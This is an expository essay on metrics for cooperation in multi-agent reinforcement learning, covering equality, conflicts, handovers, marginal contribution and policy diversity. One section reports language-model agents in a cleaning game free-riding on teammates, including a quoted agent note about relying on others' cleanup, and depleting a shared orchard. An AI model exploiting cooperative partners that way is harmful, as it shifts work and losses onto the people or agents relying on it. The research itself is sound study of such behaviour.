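The number of active harvesters can also fall without a time-out beam. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) trained groups of five agents in Harvest, with an extra reward for actions that changed what other agents did. In some runs, one agent never learned to collect apples. These runs had very high collective reward, because four harvesters depleted the apples less than five would have.

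Jaques and colleagues call this a spurious solution, and they dropped every Harvest seed with such an agent from their main results. They cite *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) as precedent. The decision makes sense because they used collective reward as an indicator of cooperation. A run that scored well because one agent failed to learn would have counted as a cooperative success.

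The exclusion still removes runs in which a high total goes with an extreme division of reward, so readers of the main curves cannot tell how common that combination was. It can also change a comparison between methods. Suppose a baseline scores 500 in three seeds and 900 in two seeds with a non-learner, while a new method scores 600 in all five. The baseline averages 660 across all five seeds, which is higher than the new method's 600, but only 500 after the exclusion. Jaques and colleagues do not give the number of seeds they removed, so the effect on their own comparison is unknown. Their reported Harvest scores range from 588 to 1,073 for agents with the influence reward, against 485 for the baseline. The largest of these gaps would be hard to explain by exclusions alone, but the smallest might not be.

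As an alternative, the researchers multiplied collective reward by equality (one minus the Gini coefficient), and the influence agents again finished ahead. But this measure only modestly penalizes a run in which one agent earns nothing. If four of five agents earn the same amount and the fifth earns nothing, the Gini coefficient is 0.2, so the run keeps 80% of its score. It would still outscore a perfectly equal run if its collective reward were more than 25% higher. Reporting the number of non-learners, with results both including and excluding their seeds, would have been more informative.

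### What the Gini coefficient misses

The Gini coefficient compares every agent's return with every other agent's. The second warehouse team's returns are (12, 12, 1, 0), so the differences between pairs are 0, 11, 12, 11, 12 and 1, which add up to 47. The formula counts each pair twice, giving 94, and divides by $2N\sum_i R_i = 2\times4\times25 = 200$. The coefficient is 0.47, and equality is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$. The first team, whose agents made 6 deliveries each, has an equality of 1.

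Suppose that at a later checkpoint the returns are (0, 1, 12, 12). The two busiest agents have almost stopped delivering, and the other two have taken over. Equality is still 0.53, because the formula doesn't depend on which agent earned which return. The divergence measure based on each agent's share of the deliveries is 0.92, close to its maximum of 1. The total and equality can therefore both stay constant while the agents almost completely exchange roles.

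Perolat and colleagues found low equality on two of the maps whose walls made territories easy to defend. To find out whether the same agent stayed rich, they picked the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes and followed its reward through the rest of training. Its advantage faded on a map with equally productive regions but lasted on a map with one richer region.

Equality also depends on whether it is computed before or after averaging over episodes. Suppose the warehouse team alternates between (12, 12, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 12, 12) from one episode to the next. Equality is 0.53 in every episode, but each agent's average return is 6 or 6.5, and the equality of those averages is 0.98. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes first, which lets them distinguish agents that take turns at a low-reward job from agents that always do it.

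Equality figures from different papers may not be comparable either. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) divides by $N-1$ where Perolat and colleagues divide by $N$, so that equality reaches 0 when one agent takes everything. Dividing by $N-1$ changes the warehouse team's equality from 0.53 to 0.37. The difference is largest for two agents, where 0.53 would become 0.06.

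### Who does the cleaning?

In Clean Up, cleaning the river earns no reward, so neither returns nor equality shows who cleaned. Wei and colleagues therefore added two measures. *Contribution* is the group's total number of cleaning actions per time step. The *mutual metric* applies their equality formula to each agent's cleaning, so it is 1 if all agents clean equally and 0 if one agent does all the cleaning.

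Each pair of agents trained for 50,000 episodes, with ten seeds per method, in a hard version of the game where half of all cleaning attempts failed. One pair maximised the average of both agents' rewards. Another used a preference that combined concern for the partner's future reward and for an equal division.

| | Total reward per step | Equality of reward | Total cleaning per step | Equality of cleaning |
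|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Total cleaning was almost the same under both methods. In every run of the first method, one agent cleaned and the other ate. With the combined preference, both agents cleaned regularly in nine runs out of ten. The total amount of cleaning hid this difference, but the teams' rewards did differ, because shared cleaning produced more apples for the same effort.

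Agents trained on the group's reward did not divide it evenly. Jaques and colleagues found the same with five agents. When each agent's reward included a share of everyone else's, collective reward rose, but in every run of the game Clean Up with a total above 20, at least one agent had a return of zero or less.

### Language-model agents over repeated trials

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same two games for language models. Its cleaning game, OpenCleanup, adds hidden rules. Waste comes in different colours and shades, and an agent must make the right tool by picking up two base tools in the right order. Only seven of the sixteen possible orders work. The map and rules stay fixed for five trials of 400 steps, and agents carry written notes from one trial to the next. Each agent reads in its prompt that only the apples it eats count towards its score. Each of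 eight models played in teams of five copies, on three configurations of map and rules.

The models' weights do not change between trials, so the trials are not training checkpoints. Behaviour changes because each agent has new notes and a longer record of what it has seen. To measure how widely a team spreads the work, Guo and colleagues compute the *effective number of cleaners*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

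where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste cleared. Five equal cleaners give 5 and a single cleaner gives 1. (Applied to deliveries, the formula gives 4 for the first warehouse team and about 2.2 for the second.)

The number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that was still learning to make the tools. A drop can mean that some agents have stopped contributing or that the team has divided the work sensibly. Guo and colleagues distinguish the two by checking whether total cleaning also fell. They start from the second trial because agents spend most of the first learning the tools.

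| Model | Total cleaning, trials 2 to 5 | Returns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Stays high | Hold or rise | Specialisation |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Falls noticeably | Fall | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Falls slightly | Fall | Unclear |

A score would miss the change in the specialising teams, because fewer agents did the cleaning while returns held up. In the free-riding teams the score did fall, but it could not show which agents had stopped working, whereas the agents' notes often could. After the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. A teammate had cleared 49 cells and eaten nothing. In another note, an agent using this model wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

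The ranking of individual models is uncertain because each had only three configurations, but the decline appeared in seven of the eight models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average return in OpenCleanup and one of the most even distributions of return, so a high score did not require an uneven outcome.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. Ranked by total apples collected, this mixed team would come second, behind the team made up only of Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of every other team of identical models. But within the mixed team, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning and gained the most from being in the mixed team.

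In the harvesting game, one cooperative agent could not make up for the others. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard productive for longer than any other team, though never for a full trial. In the mixed team, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent soon concluded that apples it left to regrow would mostly go to others, and stopped leaving them. The orchard then ran out as early as it did for teams of the other models.

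### Should a utilitarian care only about the total?

A utilitarian might accept all of this and still judge the team by its total. If the aim is the greatest sum of reward, 25 parcels are better than 24, whoever delivers them. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes fairness as "often orthogonal" to efficiency, which implies that an unequal team can still be efficient.

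Some results favour the utilitarian. In Escape Room, another game that Mohamed and colleagues studied, three of five agents must lose one point each to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and gain ten each. The best possible total is 17, whether the same three agents always pull the lever or everyone takes turns. Every learner that solved the game settled on having the same agents pull it each time. When the researchers added a running record of who was ahead, the losses were spread more evenly, but the team earned only about a quarter of the best total because the agents had no signal of whose turn it was. Equality can also be high when the outcome is bad. In Harvest, Wei and colleagues' selfish agents had an equality of 0.99 while they depleted the field, and earned about a third less than the fairness-minded agents, whose equality was 0.96.

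However, the objection assumes that reward measures the wellbeing that utilitarians add up, whereas a return is a sum of points that a designer assigned. If each extra parcel benefits its deliverer less than the one before, so that $R$ parcels are worth $\sqrt{R}$, total wellbeing is 9.8 for the even warehouse team and 7.9 for the uneven one. A utilitarian would then choose the even team, although it delivers fewer parcels. Ranking teams by Nash welfare involves a similar assumption, because it gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of $\log(1+R_i)$.

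Designers also choose which harms lower the group's total, and by how much. A hit carries no penalty in Perolat and colleagues' game. In the versions of Harvest and Clean Up that Jaques and colleagues used, the shooter loses 1 point for firing and the target loses 50 for being hit, so each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points.

The other measures are useful even to someone who accepts the raw total as the goal. After 3,000 episodes, Perolat and colleagues compared the average return of groups with different numbers of taggers. Each agent earned more by tagging, whatever the others did, so self-interest pushed the whole group towards tagging. But average return was highest when seven agents did not tag. The fall in peace pointed to tagging as the behaviour keeping the mature group's total down, whereas its efficiency, though past its early peak, might have looked like the best available.

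## How differently do teams with equal scores work together?

Splitting a shared reward by agent reveals nothing about how teammates work together, so researchers count events instead. They have found that teams with nearly equal scores can differ several-fold in how often members get in each other's way and how often one member uses what another has prepared, though some of these differences are small in absolute terms.

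### Agents that choose the same task

Cardei and colleagues built the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT) to study one kind of coordination failure, in which two agents pick the same task. Between three and nine identical agents start from one point on a grid that holds 6 to 100 tasks. A free agent picks a task, travels to it, works on it for a fixed number of time steps and becomes free again. It can't switch tasks on the way, and the software steers it, so its only real decision is which task to pick. Every agent can see the whole grid.

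If several agents pick the same task at the same moment, the nearest one gets it and the others stand idle for one time step. Free agents may not choose to idle while tasks remain, so until the tasks run out, all idling comes from these clashes. Cardei and colleagues count a *conflict* for each task that more than one agent picks, and measure *forced idling* as the number of agents that lose out. For example, three agents picking one task make one conflict and two idle agents. The rates below are averages per decision step, which is a time step when at least one agent has to choose.

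Conflicts and forced idling are both useful to count. FDQN uses one central learner to choose for the whole team, while in IQL each agent learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. With five agents and twelve tasks, both methods produced 0.260 conflicts per decision step, but forced idling was 0.303 under FDQN and 0.533 under IQL. An FDQN conflict usually involved two agents and an IQL conflict about three.

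Conflicts lower the score only by wasting time, because the reward has no separate penalty for them. At each time step, the team loses one point for every agent that does not complete a task. A completed task earns 30 points early in the episode and slightly less as time passes, plus a bonus of 10% for every task the team has completed so far.

### How often did close scores hide different behaviour?

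Cardei and colleagues tested nine learning methods in nine configurations of agents, tasks and grid size, with five seeds each. One method was too expensive to run in the six larger configurations, which leaves 276 pairs of methods to compare. They report how many pairs had average returns within 1%, 2% and 3% of each other, and how many of those differed at least twofold in forced idling or conflicts. Subtracting each count from the next gives separate bands:

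| Gap in return | Pairs | Twofold gap in forced idling | Twofold gap in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 121 | 38 (31%) | 31 (26%) |
| 1% to 2% | 78 | 42 (54%) | 27 (35%) |
| 2% to 3% | 45 | 23 (51%) | 18 (40%) |

Pairs with closer scores were less likely to differ twofold, so close scores are some evidence of similar behaviour, but only weak evidence. Nearly a third of the 121 closest pairs still had a twofold gap in idling, and nine of the 121 differed at least fivefold in one count or the other.

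The two columns of gaps overlap. Among pairs with scores within 1% of each other, every pair with a twofold gap in conflicts also had one in idling, so the number with a twofold gap in *either* count is still 38. Teams with similar scores differed less in how many different tasks their agents took on at once and how quickly they finished tasks.

One of the widest gaps in behaviour between teams with similar scores appeared with five agents and 100 tasks on the largest grid. IQL scored 6,106 and MAA2C scored 6,090, a difference of 0.3%. MAA2C's agents act separately but learn with help from a shared evaluator that sees the whole state. Forced idling was 0.154 per decision step for IQL and 0.017 for MAA2C. Variation between seeds is far too small to explain this ninefold gap.

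### How much do these ratios mean?

The ninefold gap in conflicts amounts to very little time. At least one agent gets a task at every decision step, so an episode with 100 tasks has at most 100 such steps. IQL's team therefore lost at most about 15 agent-steps to conflicts per episode, and MAA2C's lost at most about 2. An episode lasts roughly 500 time steps, or 2,500 agent-steps for a team of five, so the difference is about half a percent of the team's time. IQL's team even finished tasks slightly faster on average. The conflicts barely change the return because they have little effect on the task in this configuration.

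Clashes could matter more outside STAT, which has a built-in referee that settles each one before any agent moves. Without a referee, two agents might cross the grid before discovering they had chosen the same task. The referee also makes the counts easy to interpret, which is a fair reason to have one in a test environment.

Ratios of small counts are also noisy. In the smallest configuration, DQN (a single central learner that evaluates every combination of the agents' choices) and IPPO (a version of PPO in which each agent learns independently) had returns within 0.1% of each other but a twofold gap in forced idling, at 0.093 and 0.040. However, the 95% margin on DQN's figure is 0.073, and the difference in idling was not statistically significant. Pairs like this one may be in the count by chance.

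A percentage gap in return is a questionable measure of closeness too, because it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. All nine methods scored within 1.7% of one another in the smallest configuration, partly because the six tasks there are worth 243 points before any deduction for time, and every team that finishes them collects most of that. IQL's team completed tasks 11% more slowly than DQN's, but its return was only 1.5% lower, at 211.73 against 215.05. If the designers had subtracted 200 points from every episode, the best policy would be the same, but the returns would be 11.73 and 15.05, a gap of 22%. Across the whole study, 88% of pairs had returns within 3% of each other, but that figure depends as much on the reward formula as on the teams.

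In the largest configurations, five seeds are also too few to show that two scores are within 1% of each other. The 95% margins for IQL and MAA2C with 100 tasks are each more than 200 points, or over 3% of the return. Their observed averages differ by 0.3%, but the true difference could be several percent.

The 276 comparisons also contain duplicates, but these do not inflate the main result. MAPPO, a version of PPO with a shared evaluator, has exactly the same results as IPPO in seven of the nine configurations, down to the last printed digit. The two methods may coincide because every agent already sees the full state. Counting each duplicated team once leaves 98 pairs within 1% instead of 121. Based on the published idling rates per decision step, 28 of the 98 pairs (29%) have a twofold gap, compared with 32 of the 121 (26%). The published count is 38 rather than 32, probably because it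 is based on a different version of the idling measure.

### The same method with and without a penalty

All these pairs set one learning method against another. Two further comparisons hold the method fixed.

The simpler one changes the size of the team. When FDQN controlled five agents instead of three on the same grid with twelve tasks, its return rose from 499.7 to 503.7, a difference of less than 1% that was not statistically significant. The larger team completed tasks about 49% faster, and its forced idling roughly doubled, from 0.147 to 0.303. The return stayed level because the two extra agents each subtracted a point per time step, which cancelled most of the benefit of finishing sooner.

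For the other comparison, Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with five agents and twelve tasks. They kept the same seeds and training budget but subtracted one point from the training reward for every agent that lost a conflict. They then evaluated the teams on the original reward. QMIX, one of the three methods, combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team.

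| Method | Fall in conflict rate | Conflict rate after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | 11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | 3.8% | 0.233 |

Task return changed by less than 0.4% for each method. This comparison is better evidence than the 276 pairs, because only the penalty differs and the direction of the change was predictable. FDQN's conflicts fell by more than a fifth, which anyone who looked only at task return would have missed. The IQL result is less convincing, because its 3.8% change is about as large as the margin of error on its conflict rate in the main results.

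The penalty was mild. The team already loses one point for the time step wasted when an agent loses a conflict, and the experiment raised that to two points in an episode worth about 500. A heavier penalty might reduce conflicts further, or it might begin to lower the task return. The reported rates are also inconsistent. A fall of 22.4% to 0.076 implies that FDQN started at about 0.097, but the main results list 0.260 for the same method and configuration. The rates themselves are therefore uncertain, even if the percentage changes are right.

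Cardei and colleagues also plotted conflicts and idling over the course of training. In the smaller configurations, teams often completed tasks faster as return rose, but they did not necessarily have fewer conflicts. The study did not compare checkpoints with equal returns, which would have directly tested how differently teams with equal scores work together.

### Foraging, and a warehouse with few collisions

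These conflicts are specific to STAT, so Cardei and colleagues used other counts on two established benchmarks. In Level-Based Foraging, every agent and every item of food has a level. Agents next to an item can collect it only if the combined level of those trying at the same moment is at least the item's level.

With two agents that could see the whole grid, MAPPO had a return of 0.984 and IQL 0.994. The MAPPO team failed in 53% of its attempts to collect food, compared with 19% for the IQL team, which also collected food 16% faster. Limiting the agents' view gave a similar result. Return here closely follows the share of food that the team collects, so two teams that clear the grid have nearly the same score however long they take. IQL's advantage did not carry over to three agents, where its return with a full view fell to 0.303 while MAPPO's stayed at 0.984.

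A low failure rate can also mean that agents hardly try. In that three-agent setting, QMIX had the lowest rate of failed attempts and the shortest delays, but its team collected only 0.16 of the three items on average.

Robotic Warehouse, in which agents carry requested shelves along shared aisles, is a starker case. In one layout with four agents, other agents or obstacles blocked 0.16% of the MAPPO team's forward moves and 2.3% of the IPPO team's. The MAPPO team's aisles were clearer because it did little work, not because it was better organised. It made 0.12 deliveries per episode of 500 time steps, against 2.7 for the IPPO team.

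The logged number of time steps per delivery made MAPPO look more efficient than IPPO in this layout, at 42 against 132. MAPPO's average was too low because the logging software recorded a zero for any episode without deliveries. Dividing 500 steps by MAPPO's 0.12 deliveries per episode gives more than 4,000 steps per delivery. The returns were far apart, so the score correctly identified the better team, and the behavioural counts were misleading on their own.

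### Required and optional cooperation

Agents can stay out of one another's way without helping each other, and whether they need to help depends on the task. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) define a problem as having *required cooperation* if no single agent could solve it alone. They prove that deciding whether a problem requires cooperation is intractable in general, but they also identify conditions that can make cooperation necessary. If none of these conditions holds, one agent can solve the problem by itself and cooperation is optional.

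In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the meal. In a kitchen called Forced Coordination, neither cook can do this alone. In another, Counter Circuit, one cook can make every soup while the other stands idle, or they can pass onions to each other across a counter. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that many distinct joint plans in Overcooked achieve similar returns.

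Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, compared how much cooks relied on each other in these two kitchens. They describe every action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts that it makes true. Putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking it up requires that fact. If $a_j$ is an action by one agent and $a_i$ is a later action by the other, the two are *interdependent* when

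$$\mathrm{add}(a_j)\subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i),$$

where $\mathrm{add}(a_j)$ is the set of facts that the earlier action makes true and $\mathrm{pre}(a_i)$ the set that the later action requires.

Two cooks could satisfy this condition by passing one onion back and forth, so Biswas and colleagues add two more. The object must end up as part of the goal, such as an onion in a finished soup. The handover must also not be part of a loop, meaning that the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver has not held it in that state before. A handover that meets both conditions is a *constructive interdependence*.

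The definition leaves out some sensible teamwork. Two cooks who each fill a separate pot and keep out of each other's way have no interdependence, even if they divide the work well. A count of zero therefore can't distinguish an efficient division of labour from one cook doing everything.

### What happened in the kitchen

The study tested four published agents, COLE, HSP, MEP and FCP, all designed to work with unfamiliar partners. Their designers first generate a varied population of partners and then train one agent with partners from it, mainly to maximise the task reward. In self-play, where each agent cooks with a copy of itself, the results in the optional kitchen were:

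| Agent | Score | Constructive handovers | Other handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 6.58 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 12.32 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 10.19 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 0 |

COLE and HSP have equal scores, but COLE's cooks made more than five times as many constructive handovers, meaning ones that helped to make a soup. Each team probably served six soups, since the scores are multiples of 20 and a delivered soup earns 20 points in the related Overcooked V2, according to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026). The teams also made a similar number of handovers in total, about 17 for COLE and 14 for HSP, but 61% of COLE's were constructive, compared with 13% of HSP's.

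Teams with equal scores did not always behave so differently. When the partner was a model trained to imitate human players, COLE and FCP both scored 100 in the same kitchen, with 7.5 and 6.0 constructive handovers. HSP scored highest there, at 160, with only 4.5 constructive handovers.

Biswas and colleagues also paired each agent with a scripted cook that put onions on the counter for its partner to use. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and MEP 76%, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and delivered nothing. COLE and HSP had equal scores in self-play, but with this partner COLE scored 36 and HSP 0. Frequent handovers in self-play did not reliably predict success with the scripted cook, since MEP had almost no constructive handovers there but earned the highest score with the cook, 43.

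The human study recruited 36 students, five of whom took part only in a pilot. These are the averages over all games with people:

| Agent | Optional: score | Optional: constructive handovers | Required: score | Required: constructive handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 56.9 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 60.6 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 35.3 | 7.06 |

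Score and constructive handovers had a correlation of 0.81 in the kitchen where cooperation was required. In the second kitchen, where cooperation was optional, the correlation was 0.19, so handovers accounted for about 4% of the variation in score. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable proxy for cooperation in the first kitchen but not in the second.

The high correlation is less informative than it looks, because the layout guarantees that handovers follow the score. In the required kitchen, every agent averages almost exactly four constructive handovers per 20 points. A soup needs three onions and a dish, so it probably takes four handovers to get them to the cook who can use them. Serving more soups then raises both the score and the handover count. The finding would not extend to a task in which helping is necessary but its amount can vary.

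That arithmetic doesn't apply in the optional kitchen. FCP's teams had the lowest average score there but the most constructive handovers per soup, about 0.9. COLE's teams had the highest average score, with about 0.5 constructive handovers per soup.

People often tried to involve the agent, but in the optional kitchen the agents left unused 70% to 98% of the items a human had put within reach, compared with 37% to 41% in the required kitchen. These percentages may overstate how often an agent turned down help, because the method counts any onion on the counter as a possible handover, even one that a player put down just to free a hand.

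### Is low interdependence a defect if the meal is served?

If only the soup matters, HSP's team is as good as COLE's. Working independently also has an advantage, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge. Passing onions is more efficient when both cooks do it, but it can fail if one of them does not cooperate. Working alone may therefore be a reasonable policy for an agent likely to be paired with unfamiliar partners.

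They answer that the team's score can hide who made the meal possible. A human may compensate for a partner that is idle or does not adapt, and both then get credit for the high score. They also cite research on human-AI teams in which unreciprocated cooperation damages trust, cohesion and effectiveness. On this view, failing to reciprocate a partner's cooperation is a defect in the agent even when the team serves the meal.

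The argument is persuasive for agents that will work with people, but it is a better reason to measure each cook's work and response to offers than to count constructive handovers. A team in which a human makes six soups beside an idle agent could have no constructive handovers, and so could a team in which two cooks make three soups each. Only the first team has the problem that Biswas and colleagues describe, and telling the two teams apart requires a measure of each agent's contribution. The percentage of ignored offers is closer to their concern, although it is unclear what counts as an offer.

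Biswas and colleagues attribute the tendency of agents trained for teamwork to ignore a willing partner to a training problem called a *shadowed equilibrium*. When a task has several workable solutions, agents tend to settle on independent work because they rarely explore cooperation long enough to benefit from it. If so, rewarding cooperation directly should help. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained FCP, MEP and HSP for five million time steps with an extra reward for constructive interdependence, weighted at 0.3. Constructive interdependence rose steadily for all three, whereas it hardly changed under the task reward alone. Task performance was about the same with either reward.

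As with the conflict penalty in STAT, a small change to the training reward altered how agents worked together while the task score stayed roughly level. But the new reward directly rewarded the behaviour that increased, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents became better partners. A stronger test would be to pair the agents with people again and see whether the agents pick up the onions left for them.

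## How can the behaviour of individual agents be measured?

The right way to measure individual agents depends on whether the question is who did the work, how much the agents differ, whether one has changed, or what kinds of behaviour occur. A measure that works for one question can fail completely on another.

### Who did the work?

The simplest measure counts events, such as completed tasks. If agent $i$ completes $c_i$ tasks, its share of the work is $s_i = c_i/\sum_j c_j$. Unlike a count of handovers, these shares distinguish a cook who makes all six soups beside an idle partner (100% and 0%) from two cooks who make three each (50% and 50%). But they credit only the agent that performs the chosen event, so they can miss a partner who contributed in other ways.

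In *Beyond Task Performance*, Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues (2026) simulated four boats that have 150 time steps to clear floating rubbish from a harbour. Two fast scouts see a wide area and add what they find to a shared map. Two slower foragers remove any rubbish they reach but see only their own position. The scouts' share of removals is zero, but they were the first to find 95% of the items that the team with learned policies removed.

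*Marginal contribution* avoids having to choose an event. It compares the team's result $R$ with its result $R_{-i}$ when agent $i$ is absent:

$$MC_i=\frac{R-R_{-i}}{R}.$$

Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues removed one boat at a time from three kinds of team and averaged the results over the same 100 episodes. The first kind used learned policies. The second was greedy, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, scouts searched at random and foragers headed for the nearest known item.

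| Team | Rubbish removed by all four boats | $MC$ of a scout | $MC$ of a forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 98.7% | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Greedy | 98.2% | 0.162 | 0.034 |
| Random search | 80.4% | 0.099 | 0.082 |

Scouts remove nothing themselves, but losing one lowered every team's score more than losing a forager did. The learned and greedy teams are also an equal-score pair at a margin of 1%, but the greedy team depended more on its scouts. When each team lost a scout, the greedy team's score fell about 1.5 times as much as the learned team's.

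An agent with a marginal contribution near zero may be useless, or a teammate may be able to do its job. Under the learned policies, the two foragers shared the collecting fairly evenly, but one of them alone could remove 95% of the rubbish.

Two interchangeable agents can both have a marginal contribution of zero. Suppose a team earns ten points if at least one of its two agents guards a door, and both do. Removing either agent leaves the score at ten, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, but removing both reduces the score to zero. If the door instead needs two guards, each agent has a marginal contribution of ten points, and their contributions add up to twice the team's score. The *Shapley value*, a standard tool from game theory, corrects for this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. When one guard is enough, the first to arrive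 adds ten points and the second adds none, so each agent's average is five. The number of teams to test doubles with each additional agent.

Dividing by the team's result can also mislead. For quantities where lower is better, such as errors in the shared map, Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues divide the increase in error after removing an agent by the resulting error. On this measure, losing a scout scores 0.87 for the learned team and 0.26 for random search, although their errors rose by similar amounts, 0.0067 and 0.0058. The scores differ because the learned team started with almost no error.

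Removing an agent also puts the others in a situation they may never have met in training, so the measure partly reflects how well they cope with its absence. A gentler test leaves the agent in place but makes some of its actions random. Straight lines fitted to the results fell by about 41 percentage points for the learned team and 45 for the greedy team as both scouts went from normal to fully random behaviour. The line only approximates the learned team's results, which fell slowly until about half of the scouts' actions were random and then fell faster.

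### Do the agents differ from one another?

Counts and removals measure results. Policies can also be compared directly, by giving two agents the same observation and comparing their action probabilities. A common choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} .$$

The KL divergence between two agents' policies is large when one agent often does what the other almost never does. If one agent turns left with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and both otherwise turn right, the divergence is 0.34. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is 4.5, and if the two agents always turn in opposite directions it is infinite. Averaging over all pairs of agents in a team gives the team's *mean pairwise KL divergence*.

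The same thing happens with continuous actions such as speeds. Suppose two agents draw their speeds from bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad W_2=|\mu_1-\mu_2| .$$

$W_2$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the means are one unit apart, the two measures behave as follows.

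| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 1 |

As $\sigma$ shrinks, the two agents' action distributions stop overlapping, so an action typical of one agent becomes almost impossible for the other and the KL divergence grows without bound. Policies often become less random during training, so the KL divergence between two agents can rise a hundredfold while their average actions stay the same. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. For deterministic policies, it is the straight-line distance between the two actions, as *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

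Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, built their measure of team diversity on the Wasserstein distance for this reason. They record the observations that all agents make in test episodes and feed each observation to both policies $i$ and $j$, whichever agent made it. The average Wasserstein distance between the two outputs is $d(i,j)$. *System Neural Diversity*, or SND, is the mean over all pairs of the $n$ agents:

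$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

In one of their tasks, four agents steer a rowing boat, two on each side, by applying a force between −1 and 1. The boat turns best when the two sides push as hard as possible in opposite directions. The distance is then 0 between agents on the same side and 2 between agents on opposite sides. Four of the six pairs are on opposite sides, so the SND is $(4\times2)/6$, or 1.33. Bettini and colleagues trained teams with SND held at a chosen level. Teams held at 1.33 earned the most reward, and those held at 0.5 and 2 both earned less, so a higher SND does not necessarily mean a better team.

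SND was also tested on a known difference between agents. Four robots each had to reach an assigned goal. They reached the same reward whether they had four different goals or all shared one, but SND was about 1.4 with four goals and below 0.1 with one. Because the two set-ups were different tasks, they are not an example of agents behaving differently on the same task for the same score. When three robots shared a goal and the fourth had its own, SND was about 0.8. That single figure cannot show which robot differed, but the table of pairwise distances does, because the fourth robot was almost 1.5 away from each of the others, while they were within 0.12 of one another.

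SND has practical limits too. Its value depends on the units of the actions, so recording speeds in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies it by 100. It also needs a meaningful distance between actions, and there is none between "turn left" and "pick up". Finally, the agents must share the same kinds of observation and action. *Graph-SND* (2026), which restates the measure, notes that agents with different kinds would first need a mapping between those kinds.

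### Which states should the comparison use?

SND measures differences between policies by comparing them on the same observation, so two agents that run copies of one policy always have an SND of zero, even if they act differently because they see different things. Bettini and colleagues had two identical robots carry a rod through a gap, with a load fixed off-centre on the rod. Teams with one shared policy and teams with two separate policies both reached the maximum reward. The separate policies had a much higher SND, but robots with a shared policy could also take on two different roles, because each could infer from its observations how the load affected it.

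Comparing agents when each acts on its own observations can make them look different even if they have the same policy. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two football defenders with the same role who respond differently because they see different things. The KL divergence between their action distributions would be high even if each would have done the same in the other's place.

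Measuring behaviour also requires choosing where the observations come from. Bettini and colleagues take them from episodes that the agents play, because a policy's output can be arbitrary in situations absent from its training. They use several episodes because episodes vary. When comparing two checkpoints, it is safer to pool episodes from both, since observations from the first alone would miss any place that only the second checkpoint's agents visit.

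Averaging over many observations can hide a difference that matters in only a few. In another task, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rod, had to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small one. Teams with a single shared policy never got through, because the robots could not observe their own sizes and so could not learn which gap to take. Teams with separate policies succeeded, yet their SND fell during training. Bettini and colleagues explain that the robots need to differ only at the start, when they line up with the gaps, and can act alike for the rest of the episode.

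Suppose the robots' actions are at distance 2 for the first three steps of a 50-step episode and 0 afterwards. The average distance is 0.12, the same as for two robots that differ by a trivial 0.12 at every step. Averaging would similarly obscure the change in the warehouse agent's behaviour, which occurs only at a doorway. Plotting the distance by time step, or listing the observations where it is largest, would distinguish these cases.

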